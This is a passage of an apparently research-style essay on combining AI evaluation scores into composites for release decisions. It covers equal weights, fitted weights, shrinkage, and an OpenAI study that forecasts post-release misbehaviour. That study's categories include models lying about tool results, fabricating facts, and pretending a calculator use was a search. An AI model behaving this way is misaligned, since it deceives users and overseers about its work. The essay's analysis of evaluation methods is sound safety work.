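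Minimally Sufficient's blog post *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), about a later paper by Dana and Dawes, explains the result as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased, since the true weights are rarely equal, but they have no variance, because they don't change with the sample. With little data and a lot of noise, the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) give a more exact condition in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*: equal weights can do better than estimated weights when the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences between them.

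Newman (1977) was not persuaded. In *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, he ran computer simulations with known true weights and measured success by squared prediction error instead of correlation. Equal weights beat ordinary regression only when the true weights were all positive and not too far apart, and the sample had fewer than about 50 cases. Newman called this a very restricted class of conditions. However, samples of fewer than 50 are normal for frontier AI models, so whether equal weights beat regression there depends on the other two conditions.

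### How closely two composites agree

We can calculate how much the weights matter without any outcome data. Take standardised scores $z_1, \dots, z_k$ and two sets of weights, $w$ and $u$, which give the composites

$$A = \sum_i w_i z_i \quad\text{and}\quad B = \sum_j u_j z_j.$$

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations. Each score has a standard deviation of 1, so the covariance of two scores is simply their correlation, $R_{ij}$. Adding up all the pairs gives the covariance of $A$ and $B$:

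$$\sum_i \sum_j w_i u_j R_{ij} = w'Ru.$$

Here $R$ is the correlation matrix, and $w'Ru$ is shorthand for the double sum. By the same steps, the variance of $A$ is $w'Rw$ and the variance of $B$ is $u'Ru$, so

$$\text{corr}(A,B) = \frac{w'Ru}{\sqrt{w'Rw \times u'Ru}}.$$

Suppose one evaluator weights five tests 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while another weights them equally. If every pair of tests has correlation $r$, the formula becomes

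$$\text{corr}(A,B) = \frac{15+60r}{\sqrt{(55+170r)(5+20r)}}.$$

The two composites have a correlation of 0.90 if the tests are uncorrelated, 0.96 if $r$ is 0.22 (the median that Wang and colleagues found between their benchmarks) and 0.99 if $r$ is 0.6. So the two composites are nearly the same, even though the first evaluator gives the last test five times as much weight as the first test.

The first evaluator's weights are their average, 3, plus deviations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The average contributes three times the plain sum of the scores to the composite, and this part has a variance of $45+180r$. The deviations contribute a second part, uncorrelated with the first, with a variance of only $10(1-r)$. That is 18% of the composite's variance when the tests are uncorrelated, and 2.5% when $r$ is 0.6. Whatever the tests have in common adds up in the plain sum but cancels in the second part,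 because the deviations sum to zero.

The effect gets stronger with more tests, as long as they are positively correlated. If $r$ is 0.22 and half the tests are weighted 1 and the other half 3, the resulting composite correlates with an equally weighted one at 0.93 for two tests and 0.98 for 20. The statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that with enough positively correlated predictors, almost any positive weights give the same prediction.

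Two composites with a correlation of 0.90 can still rank some pairs of models in opposite orders. If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the share of such pairs is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the composites, divided by 180 degrees. For the five tests, that share is about 14% when the tests are uncorrelated, 9% when $r$ is 0.22 and 5% when $r$ is 0.6.

Whether the difference between equal and best weights matters depends on the decision. Remus and Jenicke objected to Dawes and Corrigan's use of correlation because it ignores how much worse some mistakes are than others. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set, for which a good ranking is enough. This is reasonable for university admissions, but a release decision often depends on whether a model's score passes a cut-off, and a small change in weights can move the score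 across that cut-off even if the ranking barely changes.

### From agreement to prediction

The agreement between two composites also tells us how much accuracy equal weights lose. If $A$ uses the best possible weights for predicting an outcome $y$, its errors are uncorrelated with every score. Otherwise, we could improve the prediction by changing a weight. It follows that

$$\text{corr}(B,y) = \text{corr}(A,B) \times \text{corr}(A,y).$$

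Suppose the best-weighted composite has a correlation of 0.50 with an outcome, and the equally weighted composite has a correlation of 0.90 with the best-weighted one. The equally weighted composite then has a correlation of 0.45 with the outcome.

We can also calculate the implied agreement from Dawes's table by dividing the equal-weights column by the last column. It is 0.74 for the psychiatric patients, 0.87 for grades, 0.89 for teachers' ratings and 1.00 for the ellipses. Even in one of the studies that made them famous, equal weights therefore lost about a quarter of the attainable correlation for the psychiatric patients.

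### Wainer's bound and its errors

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to show that the loss from using equal weights is small in general. He started from the idea that a small error in a weight reduces accuracy very little. If a single score has a true weight of 0.9, it explains 81% of the variance in the outcome. Using a weight of 0.8 instead lowers this by only one percentage point, because the loss is the square of the error. Dawes uses the term "flat maximum" for the way accuracy changes slowly near the best weights, which is why a rough guess can do almost as well.

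Wainer then assumed that the best weights for $k$ standardised, uncorrelated scores are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. According to his theorem, giving every score a weight of 0.5 would then reduce the proportion of the outcome's variance that the scores explain by less than $k/96$ on average.

The figure is half what it should be, because Wainer's proof leaves out the density of the uniform distribution, a factor of 2. The average squared distance from the middle of a range of width 0.5 is $0.5^2/12$, or 1/48, so the expected loss is $k/48$. With three scores, that is about 6% of the variance instead of 3%. The theorem's assumption about the weights also cannot hold for larger numbers of uncorrelated scores. With four, weights in this range would on average explain 108% of the variance, which is impossible.

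Wainer added that correlation among the scores makes the loss considerably smaller. If the true weights vary independently of each other, it doesn't, because the extra terms average out to zero and the expected loss stays at $k/48$. Positive correlation does increase the amount that the scores explain together, however, so the loss becomes a smaller share of it. Dividing the expected loss by the expected variance explained gives

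$$\frac{1}{13+12(k-1)r}.$$

This is about 8% for uncorrelated scores and 2.4% for five scores with a correlation of 0.6. The ratio avoids the problem of impossible totals because it stays the same when all the weights shrink by the same factor.

Even after these corrections, the loss is modest if no true weight is more than three times another, but Wainer assumed that this condition held. He thought that prediction very rarely required unequal weights, even when the true weights were known. Einhorn and Hogarth had defended equal weights more cautiously in 1975, and did not support them when a large sample showed that the true weights differed. Their position seems safer because the losses are twice as large as Wainer calculated.

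### Scores that pull in opposite directions

The argument so far relies on correlations being positive or close to zero. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) shows how quickly the argument fails when correlations are negative. The table compares a composite that weights two tests 1 to 3 with one that weights them equally. The last column again assumes normally distributed scores.

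| Correlation between the tests | Correlation between the composites | Pairs of models in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 8% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 15% |
| −0.33 | 0.82 | 20% |
| −0.64 | 0.68 | 26% |
| −0.93 | 0.36 | 38% |

When two tests are negatively correlated, adding them cancels most of the variation, and the remainder depends heavily on the weights. In the last row, the equally weighted composite accounts for only about an eighth of the variance in the other composite. Ignoring one test can then be better than averaging both. When the tests have a correlation of −0.64, the more important test alone correlates at 0.95 with the 1-to-3 composite, compared with 0.68 for the average of both.

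The three safety tests for AI agents described earlier (R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm) provide a realistic example, with rank correlations from −0.33 to 0.30. Suppose a developer is mainly worried about harmful compliance and thinks AgentHarm should count three times as much as each of the other two. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, the formula gives

$$\frac{4.36}{\sqrt{9.74 \times 2.98}} = 0.81$$

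as the agreement with equal weights. For three capability benchmarks with correlations of 0.675, the average that Ren and colleagues found, the same change in weights gives 0.98. Arguing about the weights of capability tests is therefore mostly a waste of time, whereas the weights of these three safety tests matter a good deal.

These correlations are uncertain. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm moved from −0.64 to 0.02 as the sample grew, which, according to the table, lowers the share of pairs that change order from one in four to one in seven.

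McClelland also argued that negative correlations are normal when people choose between good options. People can reject an option that is worse than another on every attribute without using weights. The remaining options each have some advantage over the others, so their scores tend to be negatively correlated, even if scores across the whole group are positively correlated. Similarly, a developer comparing several versions of a model can discard any version that is more dangerous than another on every test. Among the rest, one version may resist jailbreaks better while another is less likely to follow hidden instructions, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

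In one of McClelland's examples, a motoring club rated 24 cars on 11 attributes and chose a weight for each attribute. The best car scored 68 points under the club's weights. The car that would have ranked first under equal weights scored 59 under the club's weights, which is 13% lower.

McClelland and Dawes disagreed about another case, in which the Denver police needed new handgun ammunition. Policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh the ability to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury, so the researchers Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. Dawes counts this as a success because the chosen bullet was better than the standard one in both respects. But a bullet that is better in both respects beats the standard one whatever the weights. McClelland worked out that only three of the 80 bullets could come first, whatever the weights, and that equal weights picked the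 right one if stopping power deserved between 33% and 54% of the weight. If it deserved 70%, the chosen bullet provided only 65% of the value of the best one.

### Wrong signs and a single dominant test

Giving a weight the wrong sign does much more harm than getting its size wrong. For the five tests with correlations of 0.22, a composite weighted 1 to 5 still had a correlation of 0.96 with the equally weighted composite, but reversing the sign of one of the five equal weights lowers the correlation to 0.76. With only two equally weighted tests, one wrong sign produces a composite that has no correlation with the correct one.

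Wainer therefore advised discarding any predictor whose direction is unclear. For AI evaluations, his advice would exclude a programming score from a composite that covers both accidents and misuse.

Even a test that is positively correlated with the outcome may deserve no weight. Newman gives the example of three admission tests whose results have correlations of 0.47, 0.81 and 0.74 with success at medical school. The tests are also moderately correlated with each other, and the first adds almost nothing once the second and third are known. The best weights are about −0.05, 0.62 and 0.48, and the weighted sum has a correlation of 0.91 with success. Adding all three results with equal weights lowers the correlation to 0.84, but adding only the second and third gives 0.91 again. In this example, the exact weights hardly matter once the evaluator has chosen which tests to include.

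It is also possible for one test to matter far more than the others. In the most extreme case, a single test contains everything relevant and the rest are padding. If every pair of tests has correlation $r$, the squared correlation between that test and the average of all $k$ is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

Einhorn and Hogarth used this as a lower limit on the agreement between equal weights and any other positive weights. It equals 1 divided by the effective number of tests from the previous section, so equal weights are safest when the tests largely repeat each other. For five tests, the equally weighted score's correlation with the dominant test is 0.45 if $r$ is 0, 0.61 if $r$ is 0.22 and 0.82 if $r$ is 0.6. For the 12 capability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied, this correlation is about 0.84.

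A composite score for biological misuse could easily include one test that matters much more than the others. If that test measures practical virology and the other four are general safety tests unrelated to it, an equally weighted average will obscure most of the virology result.

### Missing tests and interactions

The correlation formula compares different weightings of the same scores, so it can't show whether an important test is missing. Suppose harm depends equally on a model's capability and its tendency to misbehave, and that the two are uncorrelated. A composite made only of capability tests then can't correlate above 0.71 with harm, whatever the weights. Composites with different reasonable weights might correlate almost perfectly with each other while all omitting half of what determines harm.

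A weighted sum also assumes that a change in one score has the same effect whatever the other scores are. When it doesn't, the scores interact, but a sum can still be accurate. In the experiment with ellipses, the true value was the sum of three products (size times shape, size times shade, and shape times shade), yet adding the three features gave a correlation of 0.97 with it. This worked because a higher value on any feature raised the true value regardless of the other two, a relationship Dawes calls conditionally monotone.

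Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards may interact in a way that makes adding them misleading. Suppose each is either present or absent, all four combinations are equally common, and harm occurs only when both are present. Their sum then has a correlation of 0.82 with harm. It ranks the dangerous combination highest, but it also gives a model with dangerous capabilities and strong safeguards half the maximum score, even though that model's risk is zero.

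Interactions are worse when they reverse the direction of a score's effect on risk. A model's skill at finding software flaws might reduce harm when only vetted defenders have access and increase it in an open release. No single weight for that skill is right in a composite that covers both releases, because the weight needs a different sign for each.

Adding an interaction to the composite helps only if the interaction is stable across settings. Lin and colleagues compare a linear predictor with one that also includes a nonlinear pattern learned in an earlier setting. They assume that the scores have the same distribution in both settings and that the linear part of the relationship doesn't change. If the pattern keeps its shape but becomes less than half as strong in the new setting, the linear predictor has the smaller squared error. For instance, if the learned effect is 10 points and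 the new effect is 4, including the pattern causes an error of 6 points and leaving it out causes an error of 4. If the new effect is 8 points, including it is better. Lin and colleagues point out that linear relationships can change between settings too.

### Equal at which level?

Two evaluators can both claim to use equal weights and still calculate different composites. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, tested 19 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on 1,128 harmful queries. They combined ten measures into one overall safety score. Four concern exposure to risk, such as how much of the reasoning is harmful and how often the model fails to refuse explicitly. Six concern what they call safety awareness, such as whether the model recognises harmful intent. If $E$ is the average of the first four and $S$ the average of the other six, the overall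 score is

$$\frac{(1-E)+S}{2}.$$

Weighting the two groups equally gives the individual measures unequal weights. Each exposure measure counts for 1/8 of the total and each awareness measure for 1/12, so refusing explicitly counts one and a half times as much as recognising harmful intent. Weighting all ten measures equally would give each of them 1/10.

Gao and colleagues put each measure on a scale from 0 to 1 but did not standardise the scores before combining them. The exposure averages vary more between models than the awareness averages do, with standard deviations of 16.7 and 9.9 percentage points. The official formula is therefore equivalent to giving exposure about 63% of the weight and awareness 37% on standardised scores.

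If we give every measure a weight of 1/10, the only models to change places are three versions of DeepSeek-R1 (with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters), whose official scores range only from 41.97 to 42.30. The ranking changes so little because the two groups of measures agree almost completely. When both are scored so that higher means safer, their correlation across the 19 models is 0.96. Part of that agreement may come from the method, since all ten measures use the same queries and many rely on labels from a language model.

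One of the ten measures, *Response Complexity*, may count in the wrong direction. It rises with the length of the response and of its sentences, and Gao and colleagues count higher values as safer, so a short, firm refusal would lose points. Wainer would advise dropping it, but here too the ranking hardly changes. If we average the other five awareness measures, the only difference is that EXAONE-32B moves ahead of the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

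Whether weights are equal across tests or across groups matters more when the groups disagree. In the earlier example of three near-copies of a capability test and one safety test, this choice is the 1-to-3 comparison in the table above. The two resulting combined scores have a correlation of 0.89 if capability and safety scores are uncorrelated, but only 0.68 if capability and safety scores have a correlation of −0.64.

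### Conditions to check

Equal weights are a reasonable choice for ranking models if the scores meet the following conditions. The first five concern the scores, and the rest are calculations an evaluator can do with a correlation matrix and a spreadsheet.

- For the harm and the kind of release in question, a higher score on each test means more danger, whatever the other scores are. If a test's direction is unclear, leave it out or calculate separate composites.
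- The tests cover everything that is known to matter for this harm, including how the model behaves and how well its safeguards work, as well as what it can do.
- No test is there only because it was available. A test that adds nothing to the others dilutes them, even if it is correlated with the outcome.
- No single test matters far more than the rest. If one does, report it separately or give it a larger weight.
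- The scores are standardised. Otherwise, the tests on which models differ most will have the most influence.
- The correlations between tests are positive or close to zero among the models under comparison, after removing any model that is more dangerous than another on every test. With only a handful of models, treat the correlations as guesses and try several values.
- The most lopsided weights that anyone involved would seriously defend still agree closely with equal weights. Put both sets into the correlation formula. At 0.95, about one pair of models in ten changes order, and at 0.90 about one in seven.
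- Giving every test the same weight and giving every group of tests the same weight lead to the same ranking, at least among the models that matter for the decision.
- There are too few models with measured outcomes to fit weights reliably. By Dawes's rule of thumb, that means fewer than 15 to 20 models per test.

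## Weights fitted to what happened after release

Dawes's figure of 75 to 100 models for five tests is a rough guide to when fitted weights beat equal ones. The number needed can be much lower or higher, depending on how well the tests can predict the outcome, how much they overlap and how unequal the true weights are. The developer also needs data good enough to fit the weights to.

### What the data must contain

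The number of reported incidents is a poor outcome measure because a model with 100 million users will cause more incidents than an equally safe model with one million. A rate, such as harmful responses per 100,000 responses, avoids this problem if it is measured the same way for every model. Usually only the developer has the usage records needed to calculate it.

Even a good rate can produce misleading weights, because developers act on test results before release. Suppose that models with high virology scores get strict and effective biology filters. The highest-scoring models might then cause the least biological harm, and regression would give the virology test a weight near zero or even below it. That weight could still forecast harm well for future models with the same filters, but it would be badly wrong for a model released without them. Models that developers hold back have no outcomes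 to record, so the data lack some of the most worrying cases.

Fitting also works best with independent models, but a composite that underestimates the risk of one model will probably underestimate the risk of the developer's next one. The formula for the effective number of tests also applies to models. For example, a dataset might contain six models from each of three developers, with a correlation of 0.5 between the prediction errors of any two models from the same developer. For estimating the average error, each developer's six models count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent models, so all 18 count as about five. This reduction is smaller for estimating weights if test scores vary a good deal among each developer's models.

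Evaluators can check a fitted composite by testing it on models that were not used to fit it. Psychologists have long known that this is necessary, as *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) recounts. In 1931, Selmer Larson warned that a regression's accuracy on the data used to fit it is misleadingly high. In 1951, Charles Mosier proposed splitting the sample in two, fitting the weights on each half and testing them on the other. For AI models, it would be better to leave out one developer's models at a time and test the composite on those. If a composite predicts well only when a company's earlier models were used to fit it, its weights may reflect more about the company than about the tests.

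### The cost of estimating weights

Even the best possible weights leave some of the variation in the outcome unexplained. Call the variance of this remainder the noise variance, $\sigma^2$. Fitted weights add a further error, because they come from a limited sample and so differ from the best ones. With $p$ tests and $n$ models, the expected extra squared error for a new model is

$$\sigma^2 \times \frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

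*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) proves this for independent models whose scores are normally distributed with mean zero, provided that $n > p+1$ and the outcome is a weighted sum of the scores plus noise. The result holds even if the tests are correlated with each other.

The case of a single test shows where the formula comes from. The error in the test's weight has variance $\sigma^2$ divided by the sum of the squared scores. For $n$ normally distributed scores, the average of 1 divided by that sum is $1/(n-2)$, which matches the formula for $p = 1$. Each additional test increases the numerator because its weight has its own error, and reduces the denominator because there is in effect one fewer model to fit the weights to.

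With five tests and 18 models, the extra error is 5/12, or 42%, of the noise variance, compared with only 2.6% for 200 models. Estimating a constant as well raises the figure for 18 models to 54%. If those 18 models were so alike that they carried only as much information as ten independent ones, it would be 125% even without the constant. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that whatever the distribution of scores, no fitting method can guarantee an extra error below $\sigma^2 p/(n-p+1)$, which is still 36% of the noise variance for five tests and 18 models.

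Equal weights avoid most of this cost but have a misfit, which is the variance that the best weights explain and equal weights don't. Let $\rho$ be the correlation of the best composite with the outcome, and $a$ its correlation with the equally weighted composite. If the outcome has a variance of 1, the misfit is

$$\rho^2(1-a^2).$$

In the earlier example of five tests with correlations of 0.22 and true weights of 1 to 5, $a$ is 0.96. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the misfit is about 0.02 and the noise variance is 0.75. With 18 models, estimating the weights adds 42% of the noise variance, or 0.31, to the expected squared error. Fitted weights would then have a total expected squared error of 1.06, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring the tests and predicting the average outcome for every model.

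The next table shows roughly how many models are needed before fitted weights predict better than equal weights, again with five tests and true weights of 1 to 5. The figures account for the one number that must also be fitted for an equally weighted composite, to convert its score into the units of the outcome.

| Correlation between tests | Best composite correlates at 0.5 with outcome | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
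|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 29 | 11 |
| 0.22 | 148 | 55 | 17 |
| 0.60 | 477 | 169 | 43 |

Dawes's estimate of 75 to 100 models is reasonable for the middle of the table. Fitting becomes worthwhile with far fewer models if the tests predict the outcome very well, but nobody has shown that AI evaluations predict severe harm that well. If the tests overlap heavily, fitting needs hundreds of models and improves little on equal weights. Equal weights lose their advantage with fewer models if the true weights are more unequal. If only one of the five tests mattered, the figure of 148 would drop to about 25.

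### The same pattern in economic forecasting

Economists face a similar problem when they combine several forecasts of, say, inflation into one. In theory, they can use past errors to decide how much weight to give each forecast. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 publications and reported that the simple average had performed best or nearly best in many studies. In one competition covering 1,001 economic series, the simple average did better than the other combining method the organisers tried. Clemen listed the reason it worked so well as an open question.

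Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the result to the error in estimating the weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the theory. Suppose the combined forecast is $wy_1 + (1-w)y_2$. If the estimated weight $w$ is independent of the two forecasts, estimating it increases the variance of the combined forecast by

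$$\text{var}(w) \times \text{var}(y_1-y_2).$$

A badly estimated weight therefore does little harm if the two forecasts nearly always agree, and a lot of harm if they often differ.

Claeskens and colleagues also simulated the problem, using 30 past observations to estimate the weight and repeating each setting a million times. When the two forecasts were about equally good, the estimated weight gave an error variance 3–4% larger than a plain average did. The formula in the previous subsection gives a similar figure, 1/28 or 3.6%, for one weight and 30 observations. When one forecast was much better than the other, the estimated weight reduced the variance by up to about 15%.

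A simpler method did well in both situations. It weighted each forecast by its accuracy and ignored correlations between the forecasts' errors, so it had less to estimate. It did at most about 1% worse when the forecasts were equally good, and it reduced the variance by 14% in the case where the full method gained most. Smith and Wallis also recommend ignoring these correlations.

*The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983), however, tested five procedures for estimating weights, and two were more accurate than the unweighted average. Combining forecasts is only loosely comparable to combining AI evaluations. Inflation forecasts all estimate the same quantity in the same units, so their average has an obvious meaning. A virology exam and a jailbreak test measure different things, and neither is a forecast of harm. Estimation error is still a problem with AI evaluations because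 it depends on sample size, but the simple average may not work as well for them as it has for forecasts.

### Between fitted and equal weights

A developer doesn't have to choose one or the other. Statisticians often improve a fitted weight by shrinking it, meaning that they move it part of the way towards some fixed value. De Rooij and colleagues describe how the psychologist Richard Darlington analysed this in 1978 for a single predictor. If the predictor has a correlation of $r$ with the outcome and there are $n$ cases, the best forecast multiplies the fitted weight by

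$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{(1-r^2)/r^2}{n-3}}.$$

For a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 0.60 with 18 models and 0.95 with 200. It is always below 1, so the fitted weight is never the best one to use. However, calculating the factor requires knowing the true correlation.

Darlington's formula shrinks the weight towards zero, which would mean ignoring the test. With several tests that all point towards danger, it makes more sense to shrink the weights towards each other. De Rooij and colleagues do this by writing each weight as a common weight plus a deviation, and penalising only the deviations. In one version of the method, the weights minimise

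$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j (w_j-\bar w)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome for model $i$, $z_{ij}$ is its score on test $j$, and $\bar w$ is the average weight. If $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become equal.

De Rooij and colleagues tried a variant that penalises the absolute size of the deviations from the common weight, which can set some of them to exactly zero while keeping those for which the evidence is strong enough. They predicted symptoms of depression from nine scales of a questionnaire on how people cope with emotions, and shrinking towards equality reduced the prediction error. In the more heavily penalised of two solutions, self-blame, acceptance and rumination kept the common weight, but positive reappraisal (looking for the good side of a bad event) kept a deviation in the opposite direction.

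Forecasters have adopted the idea too. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) credits Diebold and Shin (2019) with a penalty of this kind, and with a version that first drops some forecasts and then shrinks the weights of the rest towards equality. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) describes an older, Bayesian approach, in which Clemen and Winkler started from prior weights and adjusted them using the data. The resulting weights lie between the prior weights and the regression weights. For a release decision, experts could supply the prior weights.

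The simplest way to see how far to shrink is to mix the two sets of weights directly, as *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) does for forecasts. Give a share $s$ to the equal weights and $1-s$ to the fitted ones. If $V$ is the cost of estimation and $B$ is the misfit of equal weights, the expected extra error of the mixture is

$$(1-s)^2V + s^2B,$$

which is smallest when $s = V/(V+B)$. For the five tests above, with the best composite correlating at 0.5 with the outcome, the best mixture gives equal weights a share of 94% when there are 18 models and 48% when there are 200. With 200 models, mixing roughly halves the extra error compared with either method alone. With 18, it hardly improves on equal weights.

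In practice, $V$ and $B$ are unknown, so developers would have to choose the amount of shrinkage by testing several values on models left out of the fit. With 18 models, that choice is very uncertain. I would treat shrinkage mainly as a safe way to move from equal weights toward fitted ones as evidence accumulates.

### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, compares predictions from several methods with what models did after release. The aim was to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next response. Because the conversations are real, the new model receives roughly the mix of requests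 it will get after release, and it shows few signs of recognising a test.

An automated grader, itself a language model, checked each response for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate, harassment and help with violent wrongdoing, and nine concerned conduct, such as fabricating facts, lying about the results of tools or claiming to work in the background. The share of responses flagged in each category was the forecast for that category. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026.

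Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two rivals. One used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI has results on it for nine of the content categories. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating the logarithm of the rate of unsafe responses on the test to the logarithm of the rate after release:

$$\log(\text{rate after release}) = \alpha \log(\text{rate on the test}) + \beta.$$

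They then used the line to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. This is a small example of fitting evaluation scores to what happened after release. The other rival prediction, which required no tests, was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Actual rate | Simulation | Fit to Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.2's rate |
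|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

### Simulation against the fitted line

The first comparison tested whether each method could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across the three changes of model and nine content categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts for seven (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where no model had given an unsafe response on the test, so it could not predict any change. Excluding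 those three cases narrows the gap considerably, to nine out of ten for the simulation and seven out of ten for Challenging Prompts.

The simulation forecast the size of the rates for GPT-5.4 more accurately than the fitted line did in six of the nine categories. The formal test used a penalty that is lower when a forecast assigns a higher probability to the observed counts. The simulation's average penalty was lower, with a p-value of 0.0469. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if neither method is really better.) But Williams and colleagues found and corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory. Their forecasts from before the release gave a p-value of 0.13, and a revised set, made after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes, gave 0.006.

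The fitted line's slope and constant were estimated from only three earlier models. Under the assumptions used above, the expected squared error of such a fit isn't finite, because three models may have almost the same test score, which leaves the slope practically undetermined. The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing, for example, was far too low. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe responses in this category on Challenging Prompts, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.2, so the line predicted only 0.7 incidents per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, hardly lower than before.

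The poor forecasts of size therefore reflect the fitting to only three models more than any weakness in Challenging Prompts. Using a common slope for all nine categories, with a separate constant for each, would reduce the number of estimates from 18 to ten, all drawn from 27 data points. This would be another form of shrinkage, though the 27 points are far from independent.

### Simulation against no change

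Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the simulated and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible forecast would correlate highly with the actual rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the same correlation, which we calculated from the published rates, is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changes.

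The formal comparison tested the simulation against a no-change forecast, which reuses the previous model's rate. The simulation had a lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.6567). Correcting one error made a large difference to this result. The researchers had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

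The simulation improved on the simplest predictor, the previous rate, mainly where the new model behaved differently from the old one. It was closer in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the 11 where it changed by more. The best example is lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled, from 65.0 to 206.8, and the simulation forecast 198.2.

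This pattern is partly true by definition, since a forecast of no change can't be far off if little changes. A developer also can't use it to choose between the forecasts, because the actual change is unknown before release. The developer can see whether the simulation predicts a change. Based on the published figures, which are rounded, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories for GPT-5.4. It was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in only four of them, and the previous rate was closer in the other four.

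The worst of these was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 incidents per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The next release will test that estimate better than a reanalysis of this one.

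The study compares single predictors but doesn't test a composite of them. The published rates for GPT-5.4 allow a rough check of the simplest composite, a plain average of the simulation's forecast and the previous rate on a logarithmic scale. This average is typically off by a factor of 1.74, compared with 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for the previous rate. These figures are too close to rank the three methods from one release, but they give no reason to use elaborate weights for these two forecasts.

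### What the outcome measure leaves out

The forecasts and the outcomes in this study come from the same grader. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception, it misses it both before and after release, so the forecast still looks accurate. The outcome also depends on when it is measured. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. This variation is part of the noise when fitting weights to outcomes.

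The conversations came from ordinary ChatGPT users. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files and use through OpenAI's API, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses. Outside evaluators don't have access to these conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

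The larger gap concerns severe harm. All 20 categories cover misbehaviour that was common enough to count, at rates between about 2 and 320 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%. They suggest oversampling the riskiest conversations and correcting for that afterwards, but old conversations may not contain the situations in which a model with new abilities or tools would do the most damage.

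## Weights and ratings set by experts

Catastrophes are too rare to provide enough data for fitting weights, but a developer can base weights on the opinions of people who study biological weapons or cyberattacks about which test results are worrying. Some of these opinions concern facts, such as whether a model that answers more virology questions correctly would make an attack more likely. Others concern values, such as how large a theft is as bad as one death, and a virologist has no special authority on those. If the developer calculates a separate composite score for each kind of harm, the experts mostly have to answer questions of fact.

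### Asking for weights

The quickest method is direct rating. Each expert scores the importance of every test, say from 0 to 10, or divides 100 points among the tests. But "importance" is ambiguous. A weight sets how much a particular difference in one score is worth in terms of another, and an expert who says that resistance to jailbreaks matters more than knowledge of virology hasn't specified that amount.

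Swing weighting makes the question precise by stating the range of each score. Suppose a developer wants a composite for biological misuse and chooses these three tests:

| Test | Safest level | Most dangerous level | Points for the swing | Weight |
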